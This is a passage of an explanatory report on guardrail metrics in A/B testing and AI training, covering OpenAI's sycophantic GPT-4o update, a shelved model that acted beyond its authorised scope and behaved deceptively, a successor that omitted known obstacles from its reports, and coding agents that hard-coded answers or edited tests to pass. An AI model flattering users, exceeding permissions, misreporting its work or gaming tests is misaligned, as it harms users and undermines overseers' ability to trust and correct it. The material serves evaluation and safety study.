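The power guardrail stops teams from passing by running experiments that are too small. But the impact guardrail is much more lenient than a non-inferiority test. With a standard error of 0.8t, a change whose true harm is exactly t passes the impact guardrail half the time, but would pass a non-inferiority test at the usual level at most 5% of the time. A change with no effect fails the impact guardrail about 11% of the time. A non-inferiority test with 80% power would need about four times as many users, so Airbnb accepts more missed harm in exchange for faster experiments.

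The third guardrail matters mainly in large experiments. At a one-sided 5% significance level, it catches measured falls smaller than t only if the standard error is below about 0.61t. If the standard error is 0.2t, it catches any measured fall of more than a third of t.

Airbnb can also set a higher t for experiments that include a smaller share of users, so that these don't run much longer than others. With a quarter of the users, the standard error is about twice as large, so doubling t would keep the running time the same. The higher threshold makes sense if few people will ever encounter the feature, because the effect on the whole site stays small. If the company plans to extend the change to everyone, it could let through a loss it would otherwise have questioned.

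If each review needs three people for two hours, 25 reviews a month will take 150 person-hours. The outcome may also depend on who is more senior or more stubborn, because the team that owns review ratings has as much reason to block the house-rules change as the checkout team has to launch it. Someone responsible for both bookings and ratings, or for neither, should make the final decision.

### What a high override rate shows

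InfoQ reports that Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that, after review, the company stopped roughly 20% of them, or five. If every flag had been an automatic veto, Airbnb would also have blocked the other 20 or so, which its reviewers allowed. These figures don't show whether the reviewers were right.

Suppose a company tests 200 changes a month against one guardrail like Airbnb's impact guardrail, with a standard error of 0.8t. If 190 changes have no effect and ten do harm equal to t, the guardrail will flag about 20 harmless changes and five harmful ones. Reviewers who judge every case correctly will release 20 of the 25. But the number released would be the same if all 25 were harmful and the reviewers gave in to pressure 20 times, or if 20 of them did real harm that their benefits outweighed.

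The override rate also leaves out harmful changes that the guardrail never flagged. In the first case, there are five of these every month, as many as the reviewers stop. A falling rate could mean that teams are withdrawing bad changes before review, or that reviewers have become afraid to approve anything.

Rerunning the overridden experiments would help separate these explanations. The original estimates can't, because the guardrail flagged changes that looked bad, including harmless ones that looked bad only because of random error. In new data, the average effect would be near zero if the changes were harmless and near −t if they were harmful. Averaging 20 reruns of the same size would give a standard error of about 0.18t, so one month's overrides would be enough to tell the two cases apart. To judge whether the reviewers made a good trade or just gave in, the company would also need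 their written reasons and an estimate of what the headline gain was worth.

According to Statsig, Booking.com rates teams on the quality of their decisions, including whether they followed criteria set in advance when deciding to launch. Having those criteria makes it easy to tell whether an override followed a stated exception or was invented after someone saw the results.

### Using the rules together

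The three rules suit different sizes of harm, so a company can combine them. The rental site could block any change that lowers ratings by more than 2%, escalate those that lower them by 0.5% to 2%, and apply an exchange rate to smaller falls. A veto alone would ignore any fall below its threshold, whereas the exchange rate counts small falls against the change's gains. If the interval is too wide to show which band a change belongs in, the team should collect more data or escalate the decision.

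The company should set these limits before the experiment, because a manager who would have rejected a 1% fall in ratings may accept it after seeing a 3% rise in bookings. But none of the three rules helps much with a harm that nobody has measured, which was OpenAI's problem in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

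OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account of 2 May, says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

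OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked fine, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. However, OpenAI's metrics for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained partly to earn approval could be expected to earn it in the test too, so the A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests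 for hallucination and deception mainly to follow progress.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users and later described this as "the wrong call".

Neither a veto nor an exchange rate would have stopped the update, because no guardrail had been breached and there was no guardrail loss to subtract from the headline gain. Only human judgement could have stopped it, and OpenAI did exercise judgement, but it gave the testers' impressions too little weight. Neither of its posts identifies who made the decision or shows whether they were also responsible for the product's popularity.

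OpenAI responded by making problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

Letting any one of several testers block a launch will cause false alarms, just as running many inferiority tests does. Requiring two objections would reduce them, but might lead the company to ignore the only tester who has noticed a real problem. A better response to a single objection is to delay the launch long enough to measure the problem. For sycophancy, OpenAI could have asked the model 200 factual questions twice, once plainly and once after the user had stated a wrong answer, and counted how often the model changed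 its answer to agree. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so delaying it by a few days would probably have done little harm.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's secondary measures stopped a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company said on 28 September it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard.

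But the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or tell users accurately what it had done. In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking permission or used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. The improvement and the failures may be related, since a model that has learned to persist through obstacles may also be less likely to stop when it lacks permission.

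Unlike in 2025, OpenAI had measured the qualities that got worse. It had reported a new set of alignment evaluations in its safety overview for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The people deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore weigh one set of test results against another rather than against a feeling.

It is unclear which rule OpenAI followed. Jain said "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, which suggests weighing gains against losses, but also that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a veto. The press reports give no scores or threshold. They also describe OpenAI as under scrutiny that month for several security incidents involving its models, so the same results might not have stopped a launch when scrutiny was lower.

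On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception". The company's safety summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes the similar scores less reassuring.

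Leaving out known obstacles is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may also have judged the remaining fault small enough to accept. If OpenAI stated before testing how large a regression it would accept on each measure, outsiders could tell whether a model had met the standard or OpenAI had changed it.

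## Using a guardrail as a penalty or constraint in training

OpenAI made its decisions about GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra after training, when it could only release the model, delay it or go back and change it. A developer can also put a guardrail into the training objective, so that the model learns to meet it. The guardrail then affects thousands of small updates instead of a single launch decision, which makes it a target and brings the risks that Goodhart's law describes.

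### Fixed weights and constraints

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the headline reward:

maximise R − w·C

R is the model's average reward, C is its average cost on the guardrail (for example, the percentage of its answers that are harmful), and w is a fixed weight. The weight is an exchange rate like the one in the Bing example. Choosing it is hard because nobody knows in advance how much harm will remain after training with a given weight.

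With a constraint, the developer chooses the acceptable level of harm instead:

maximise R subject to C ≤ d

To enforce a tolerance, the developer sets the limit d at the starting model's cost plus the largest acceptable rise. Most training algorithms need a single quantity to maximise, so they fold the limit into a *Lagrangian*, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes in this form:

L = R − λ(C − d)

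The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is a weight that changes during training and can't go below zero. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It samples answers from the current model and estimates R and C.
2. It updates the model to increase R − λC, treating λ as fixed.
3. It updates the multiplier: new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η controls the size of the step.

Suppose the limit is 2% harmful answers and η is 0.5. Without a penalty, training would produce a model that gives 6% harmful answers, and each unit of λ lowers that rate by one percentage point.

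| Round | λ | Harmful answers | Excess over limit | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6% | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5% | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 2.25% | 0.25 | +0.125 |

The multiplier approaches 4 and the harmful share approaches 2%. A fixed weight of 4 would have given the same result, but a weight of 3 would have left 3% harmful answers, and the developer could not have known which to pick. The multiplier would also adapt if new training data raised the unpenalised share to 8%. It would rise to 6 and bring the share back to 2%, whereas a fixed weight of 4 would leave 4%.

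The details of the third step vary. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, updates the logarithm of λ, so λ gets smaller when the model is within the limit but never reaches zero. It also estimates the cost with a moving average, so one unusual batch of answers has less effect.

### Why the result sits at the limit

In the example, the harmful share stopped at 2%, although a higher λ would have pushed it lower. Whenever C is below d, the third step reduces λ, which weakens the penalty and shifts training back toward reward. If some harmful answers earn extra reward, their share then rises until it reaches the limit. λ can settle at a positive value only when C equals d, because otherwise the third step would keep changing it. If the limit had been 7%, λ would have stayed at zero and the constraint would have had no effect.

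Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method leaves the model unchanged and uses R − λC to choose among its answers. They show that expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the right λ. They also show that if this λ is positive, expected cost equals the limit. They call λ a "shadow price" for harm. In the example, a final λ of 4 means that raising the limit by 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.4 to the reward. If the developer thinks one more percentage point of harmful answers is worse than losing 4 units of reward, the limit is too loose.

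Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) report the same result in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They trained an agent to cross a grid without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, and limited each type of violation to a rate of 1%. With their preferred method, the violation rates rose towards 1% as the multipliers adjusted, and they describe the agent as using its "available cost budget". A developer who sets a limit of 2% will probably get a violation rate close to that limit, even if they hoped for a lower one.

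The true rate may be higher still, because the constraint applies only to the harm that the guardrail detects. If the guardrail detects 80% of harmful answers, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. If training then shifts the model towards harms that the guardrail tends to miss, and the share it detects falls to 50%, the true rate is 4% while the measured rate is still 2%. It is therefore sensible to set the limit below the acceptable true rate.

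A large fall in λ late in training also deserves investigation. It could mean that the model has learned to avoid harm without losing reward, or that it has found an easy way to satisfy the guardrail without avoiding the harm.

Training can also overshoot the limit repeatedly. λ keeps rising while the model is over the limit, so it may be too high by the time the model complies. The model then becomes overcautious, λ falls too far, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) analyse this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In their simplest example, two variables respond to each other as a model and a multiplier do, and every step moves them further from the solution. With a step size of 0.1, they are about 64% further away after 100 steps. Real training has more damping, but the standard guarantees cover only the average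 over all the steps, while a company releases the model from the last step. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the last model gets close to the solution if each update also anticipates the next one.

### Training with several reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward model. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of using constraints to stop a model from overoptimising several reward models at once. They wanted to find the value of each reward beyond which further gains stop improving quality, and to stop increasing the reward at that point.

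Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the real one. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for human judgement, they averaged several automatic measures of wording and variety that were not part of the reward.

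They first trained models to maximise each of the two rewards on its own. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. They call the reward's value when the evaluation score peaked its "proxy point".

Finding the proxy points separately wasn't enough, because the two rewards were correlated and the best stopping value for each depended on the level of the other. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a smooth surface to the results, and took its highest point. None of the original runs had reached this point, so it was a prediction from the fitted surface. The point differed from the two separate proxy points, and training towards it gave better results.

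Their most successful methods kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring its two rewards to reach their proxy points. One version required each reward to be at least its proxy point, so the reward's multiplier dropped towards zero once the reward was high enough. But the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why this version performed slightly worse than the second, which required each reward to equal its proxy point. The second version's multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down if it went too high.

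Both versions scored better than ordinary training with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. The second version was also more stable than the fixed weights when training ran three times as long. Lowering its targets by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner, and raising them by 10% also made the result worse.

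These results show that stopping at the right point helps, but as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, finding that point requires some access to the true goal. They used the same automatic evaluation score to find the proxy points and to judge the finished models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the results. It also tested only one small model and two rewards.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that methods like this keep the model too close to where it started. They argue that distance from the original model matters less than whether the reward model was trained on similar responses. In their tests, a reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.91% of comparisons when responses resembled its training data and on 58.10% when they did not, where guessing would have given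 about 50%. They therefore penalise only responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Another option, which doesn't require a proxy point, is to limit how much reward the model can get. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pass the reward through a curve that flattens out below 1. A response that beats a reference response by 4 points gets a reward of 0.982, and one that beats it by 8 gets 0.9997, so the model gains little from pushing very high scores higher. After training on the raw reward, a small model beat its starting version in only 0.1% of comparisons, judged by another AI model and adjusted for length. With the flattened reward, it won 70.8%. The shape of the limit mattered, since clipping the reward to a range around its average gave a win rate of zero. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, a common training method that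 compares several responses to the same prompt.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint like the one in the earlier formulas, with helpfulness as the headline metric and harmlessness as the guardrail. Paid raters compared pairs of answers on each quality separately. They also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Raters agreed more often when they judged the qualities separately (69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). The team used these ratings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

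The researchers put Alpaca-7B, an openly available chatbot model, through three rounds of training and collected new ratings each time. From the second round, they also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Human judges rated 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also found the final model more helpful.

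The new ratings and prompts probably contributed to this result too, so a comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the constraint itself. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest each improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the two moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the constraint. A finer search might have closed some of the gap. But Moskovitz and colleagues point out that even fixing the weights at the multipliers' final values might not reproduce the result, because the adjustments during training affect what the model learns.

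The guardrail in *Safe RLHF* has two weaknesses. First, the constraint relied on an imperfect measure, since the cost model correctly classified only about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the final round. Second, the team wanted every answer to be harmless, but that was too difficult to enforce, so the constraint applied to the average cost instead. Harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs, so nine harmless answers that score −1 can offset a harmful one that scores 9.

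### Constraints for driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by counting violations. Each answer either breaks a rule or doesn't, so a limit of 0.01 lets up to 1% of answers break it. This is easier to interpret, but it treats minor and serious violations as equal.

They tested the approach on a driving model. The main reward combined progress along the route with other measures such as comfort. Three constraints required the car to follow each of these rules at least 99% of the time: avoid collisions that would be its fault, stay on drivable ground, and go in the right direction. The table shows results from the main set of test scenes. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks any of the rules.

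| Training | Stayed on drivable ground | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed weights, all equal | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights, 80% on drivable ground | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Overall score as the reward | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraints | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With equal weights, the model made more progress but left the road more often, and its overall score was lower than before training. Putting 80% of the weight on drivable ground did not prevent this. Using the overall score as the reward also failed, because one violation reduced the reward to zero whatever else the car did, which gave the model little information about how to improve.

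The constraints worked best, but the car stayed on drivable ground in only 92.8% of scenes, short of the 99% target. In a second, harder set of scenes, the rate was 83.0%. The test scenes were more challenging than ordinary driving, which may explain part of the gap. A constraint applies to the situations in training, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that their multiplier may be wrong if real users' prompts differ from those used to set it. A developer therefore has to test the finished model against the limit.

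Girgis and colleagues also scale the reward and each penalty separately before adding them, which affected the results. GRPO scales rewards by how much they vary among the responses to a prompt. If it adds the reward and penalties before scaling, penalties that vary more get more influence. Among 100 responses, a rule that 50 break has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a rule that one breaks has a standard deviation of 0.1, so equal multipliers give the first rule five times the influence. Without separate scaling, the car stayed on drivable ground in 88.7% of scenes.

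They also trained models to solve school maths problems in as few words as possible, with correctness as one of the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, an earlier method for combining several rewards, averaged 127 tokens per answer and got 76.8% right. When trained with constraints instead, it averaged 257 tokens and got 88.7% right. An older constrained method got 89.1% right, with longer answers.

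### How large a penalty has to be

Constraints on average behaviour and penalties for each detected exploit both work by making violations less rewarding. Suppose an exploit gains 10 units of reward, a detector catches it 90% of the time, and the model keeps the gain but receives a penalty P when caught. The average net reward from the exploit is then 10 − 0.9P. With a penalty of 8, the model still gains 2.8 on average, while with a penalty of 12 it loses 0.8. The break-even penalty is 10/0.9, or about 11.1.

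But the penalty gives much less protection against a variant of the exploit that the detector catches only 10% of the time. At a penalty of 12, the variant is still worth 8.8. If the model produces it by chance, training will reinforce it.

Raising the penalty further lowers the expected reward for honest work. Suppose honest attempts earn 4 on average, because the model often fails, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them.

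| Penalty | Exploit (90% detection) | Variant (10% detection) | Honest attempt (5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 12 | −0.8 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | −80 | 0 | −1 |
| 120 | −98 | −2 | −2 |

A penalty of 8 is enough to give honest work a higher value than the original exploit, even though the exploit's value is still positive. No penalty works for the variant. Honest work matches the variant's value only at a penalty of 120, when both have a value of −2 and the model would do better not to try. The developer would have to improve the detector, reduce its false alarms or make honest work more rewarding.

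Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made this comparison for a real case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. With a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, an exploit in their coding tasks earned an average reward of 0.8, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25. Including easier problems reduced reward hacking, as one would expect if honest attempts are more likely to succeed on them.

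Most training runs still ended in reward hacking when the model was penalised for setting off realistic detectors. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were only 70% or 90% accurate worked as well as or better than realistic detectors that had been at least as accurate before training.

### The case for training on guardrails

Despite these problems, training on guardrails is an easy way to remove common exploits. A developer who only checks a guardrail at the end can reject a bad model but can't improve it. About 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful, so it would have failed a launch limit of 5%, and choosing among several similar copies wouldn't have helped. Three rounds of *Safe RLHF* produced a model that could pass.

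Removing the common exploits also makes human review more useful. Suppose 30% of a coding agent's solutions tamper with the tests and another 1% contain a rarer exploit. Reviewers who read 200 solutions will find about 60 cases of tampering and two of the rarer exploit. If training on an automatic check removes the tampering, reviewers can spend their time studying the rarer exploits and checking whether they have become more common.

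Training against a detector doesn't always fail. In later experiments, Wong and colleagues used what they had learned from the coding tasks to design better interventions for medical chat and biography writing. Some of these reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

The best guardrails to train on are those that are hardest to fake, so random-input checks are safer than an AI reviewer's approval. The developer should still keep at least one other measure out of training, because a good score is weaker evidence of good behaviour once the model has learned to produce it.

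## Holding a guardrail back as an independent check

A *held-out check* is a guardrail that the developer leaves out of training and uses only afterwards, to accept or reject the finished model. Rejecting models also selects for a good score, though more mildly than a penalty does. Under some assumptions, this selection doesn't reduce the check's value, however many models the developer rejects.

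### Rejecting bad models and trying again

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and only 10% of them would produce a good model, one that serves the true goal. A test correctly classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones, but a small change to almost any bad model that fails would make it pass.

The developer could pick an idea at random, train a model, test it, and throw it away if it fails. Out of 100 such models, the results would be:

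| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Bad | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 82 |

Half of the models that pass are good, so the test raises the developer's chance of getting a good model from 10% to 50%.

The developer could instead penalise models during training for failing the test. Nearly every model would then pass. But a bad model needs only a small change to pass, and training may well make that change and leave the model bad. The share of good models could stay at 10%, and the developer would have no working test left to identify them.

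The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule. The 10% is a guess about what training would do. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds that a passing model is good = odds that any model is good × (share of good models that pass ÷ share of bad models that pass)

The starting odds are 1 to 9, and the ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the two gives even odds. Discarding models leaves the ratio at 9 because the test never influences how any model is made.

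The method is expensive. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 attempts for each pass. If a training run costs $100 million, each passing model costs about $560 million.

Adding a second test that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first test's, would raise the chance that a passing model is good from 50% to 90%. Of the nine good and nine bad models that pass the first test, 8.1 good ones and 0.9 bad ones would pass the second on average. It would take about 11 attempts to get each model that passes both. As with the exploit detectors discussed earlier, much of the benefit disappears if the tests make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second test raises the chance only to 63%.

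A poor test doesn't help much even when the developer holds it back. If 1% of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being good.

### When training on the test is better

Critics of this argument reply that the 10% is not fixed. Training on a test can raise the share of good models as well as reduce the likelihood ratio. Holding the test back is better only if the harm from a lower ratio would outweigh the benefit of a larger share.

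In the worst ordinary case, training on the test makes it useless. Every model passes, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that a passing model is good equals the new share of good models. Holding the test back gives a 50% chance, so training that raises the share from 10% to 40% is still worse, but training that raises it to 60% is better and takes the developer one attempt instead of 5.6.

| Method | Share of good models | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is good |
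|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Train on it, test now useless | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Train on it, test now useless | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Train on it, test partly blunted | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Train on it, test partly blunted | 40% | 3 | 67% |

Training on a test is most likely to raise the share of good models early on, when a model is too weak to fake a good result. If the good habits it forms then are hard to change later, they will already be in place by the time the model can game the test. A developer who knows how to build a property into every model should do so, even though a test for that property will then provide no information.

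Holding a test back doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful, either. A capable model may be able to fake a test it has never met in training, and its training data may include descriptions of similar tests. For tests like that, the developer does better to reject models partway through training, which also takes less compute. If the verdict is equally accurate after a tenth of the run, the 4.6 failures use 0.46 of a run in total, and the whole process takes about 1.5 runs instead of 5.6.

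Training on a test can also make the test worse than useless. Suppose the test counts the mistakes a model admits to, and fewer is better. A model that hides its mistakes will score better than a mostly good model that reports its few faults. If bad models become more likely to pass than good ones, the developer would be better off ignoring the test.

The reply is correct as mathematics, and the original argument depends on its assumption that training leads models to evade the test because that is easier than behaving well. Both outcomes occur in practice. Human judges found far fewer harmful answers after *Safe RLHF* had trained on its harm guardrail, whereas most of Wong and colleagues' coding runs ended in reward hacking despite penalties from realistic detectors. A developer with several tests can find out which outcome to expect by training a model on one test and holding out the others.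 If the held-out tests find less bad behaviour, training has raised the share of good models. If they also get worse at catching the bad behaviour that remains, they were less independent of the training test than they looked.

### Few retries and related attempts

The 50% figure is based on the assumption that the developer can keep trying until a model passes. A developer might instead be limited to a few runs, and release the last model even if they all fail.

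| Runs the developer can afford | Chance that at least one model passes | Chance that the released model is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 23% |
| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 43% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

With one run, the test makes no difference, because the developer releases the model whether or not it passes. With five runs, holding the test back gives 32% good models, which is now lower than the 40% from the training method described earlier. The case for holding a test back is therefore weakest for the largest models, which few developers can afford to train several times. The case is stronger if the developer is willing to release nothing when every model fails, since a model that passes still has a 50% chance of being good.

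The argument also assumes that the attempts are independent. Real attempts come from the same team, use much of the same data and often differ only in a few settings, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of the developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1.2%.

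Anyone judging a model by a held-out check therefore needs to know how many earlier models failed it. A developer who reports only that the model passed may omit the most important evidence.

### Searches that learn from the check

Developers decide what to change by looking at why a model failed, so the check influences how the next model is made. Suppose that in the original example the developer repairs each of the 82 models that fail, and half of the repairs get the model through the check without making a bad model good. Another 40.5 bad models and 0.5 good ones now pass, so only 9.5 of the 59 passing models, or 16%, are good. If the developer had thrown the failures away, 50% would have been good.

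A repair that fixes the underlying cause is different because it could turn a bad model into a good one. Once the developer has used the check's result to make a repair, that check can't show which kind of repair it was, but a fresh check could.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares ways of exploiting a scorer with and without training a model's weights. Picking the highest-scoring of many outputs can be enough to exploit it, since the scorer often overrates the winner. Accepting the first model that reaches a fixed threshold avoids this problem, since the developer gains nothing from a score far above the threshold. Searches that carry something from one round to the next, such as revised instructions, can also accumulate exploits.

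In one of Wahi's examples, a company's system searched for better instructions for a model that identified defects. One revision raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the model had picked up wording that the judge tended to accept. Precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change. It exposed the exploit because it didn't depend on the judge. If the company had also searched for higher precision, precision would have become easier to game, because each use of a check gives the search more information about how to pass it.

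### Hidden tests for coding agents

Programming is convenient for trying held-out checks because a researcher can show an agent some of a program's tests and hide the rest. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming tasks. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, a testing script and most of the tests. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and didn't tell the agents about them.

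The agents could cheat by copying expected answers into their code, having the code read them from the test file, or editing the tests. Copied answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues also used AI judges to read the solutions and a program to detect changes to the test files. A person reviewed the solutions these methods flagged.

For nine of the problems, the tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents cheated much more on these problems, as the table shows. A "heuristic" solution, such as code that returns 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right, works for many inputs but doesn't solve the general problem.

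| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 sound problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

The hidden tests failed some honest solutions and passed some heuristic ones. Fourteen solutions passed all of the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every hidden test because the collection's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. The hidden tests caught every hard-coded solution to a sound problem.

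If a single failure is enough to flag a solution, adding hidden tests catches more shortcuts but also flags more honest solutions. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of inputs, while an honest solution with a small bug is right on 99%. With ten hidden tests drawn at random, the shortcut passes all of them 35% of the time and the honest solution fails at least one 10% of the time. With fifty tests, the shortcut almost never passes them all, but the honest solution fails at least one 39% of the time. It is better to require three or more failures out of fifty before a review, which catches 89% of the shortcuts and flags only about 1% of the honest solutions. The honest attempts that *EvilGenie* wrongly flagged had each failed just one hidden test, which fits this pattern.

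Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to a good AI judge. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as they know, missed no cheating. But they reviewed only 27 solutions in full and spot-checked some of the others, so they could easily have missed a cheat that fooled every detector. Contest programs are also short, so the result may not hold for longer code. Hidden tests still cost less than a judge, and an agent can't pass them by writing a persuasive comment in the code.

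The May 2026 version of the paper adds newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gabor and colleagues find no significant overall trend in cheating over time. They find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but can't rule out that the cheating has only moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set.

A hidden test also can't show that an agent tried to cheat and failed. Some agents in *EvilGenie* hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured how much this matters for training a detector. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, the model in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, and kept 12 hidden tests for each problem. An AI judge labelled the attempts that used a shortcut.

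Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors to recognise any shortcut, and others to recognise only successful exploits, meaning shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. They then measured how often a detector gave a shortcut a higher score than an honest attempt at the same problem, where guessing would give 0.5. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, this rate was between 0.962 and 0.998 for detectors trained on all shortcuts. For those trained only on successful exploits, it was between 0.133 and 0.650, with some doing worse than guessing, because they had learned to classify failed attempts to cheat as honest work.

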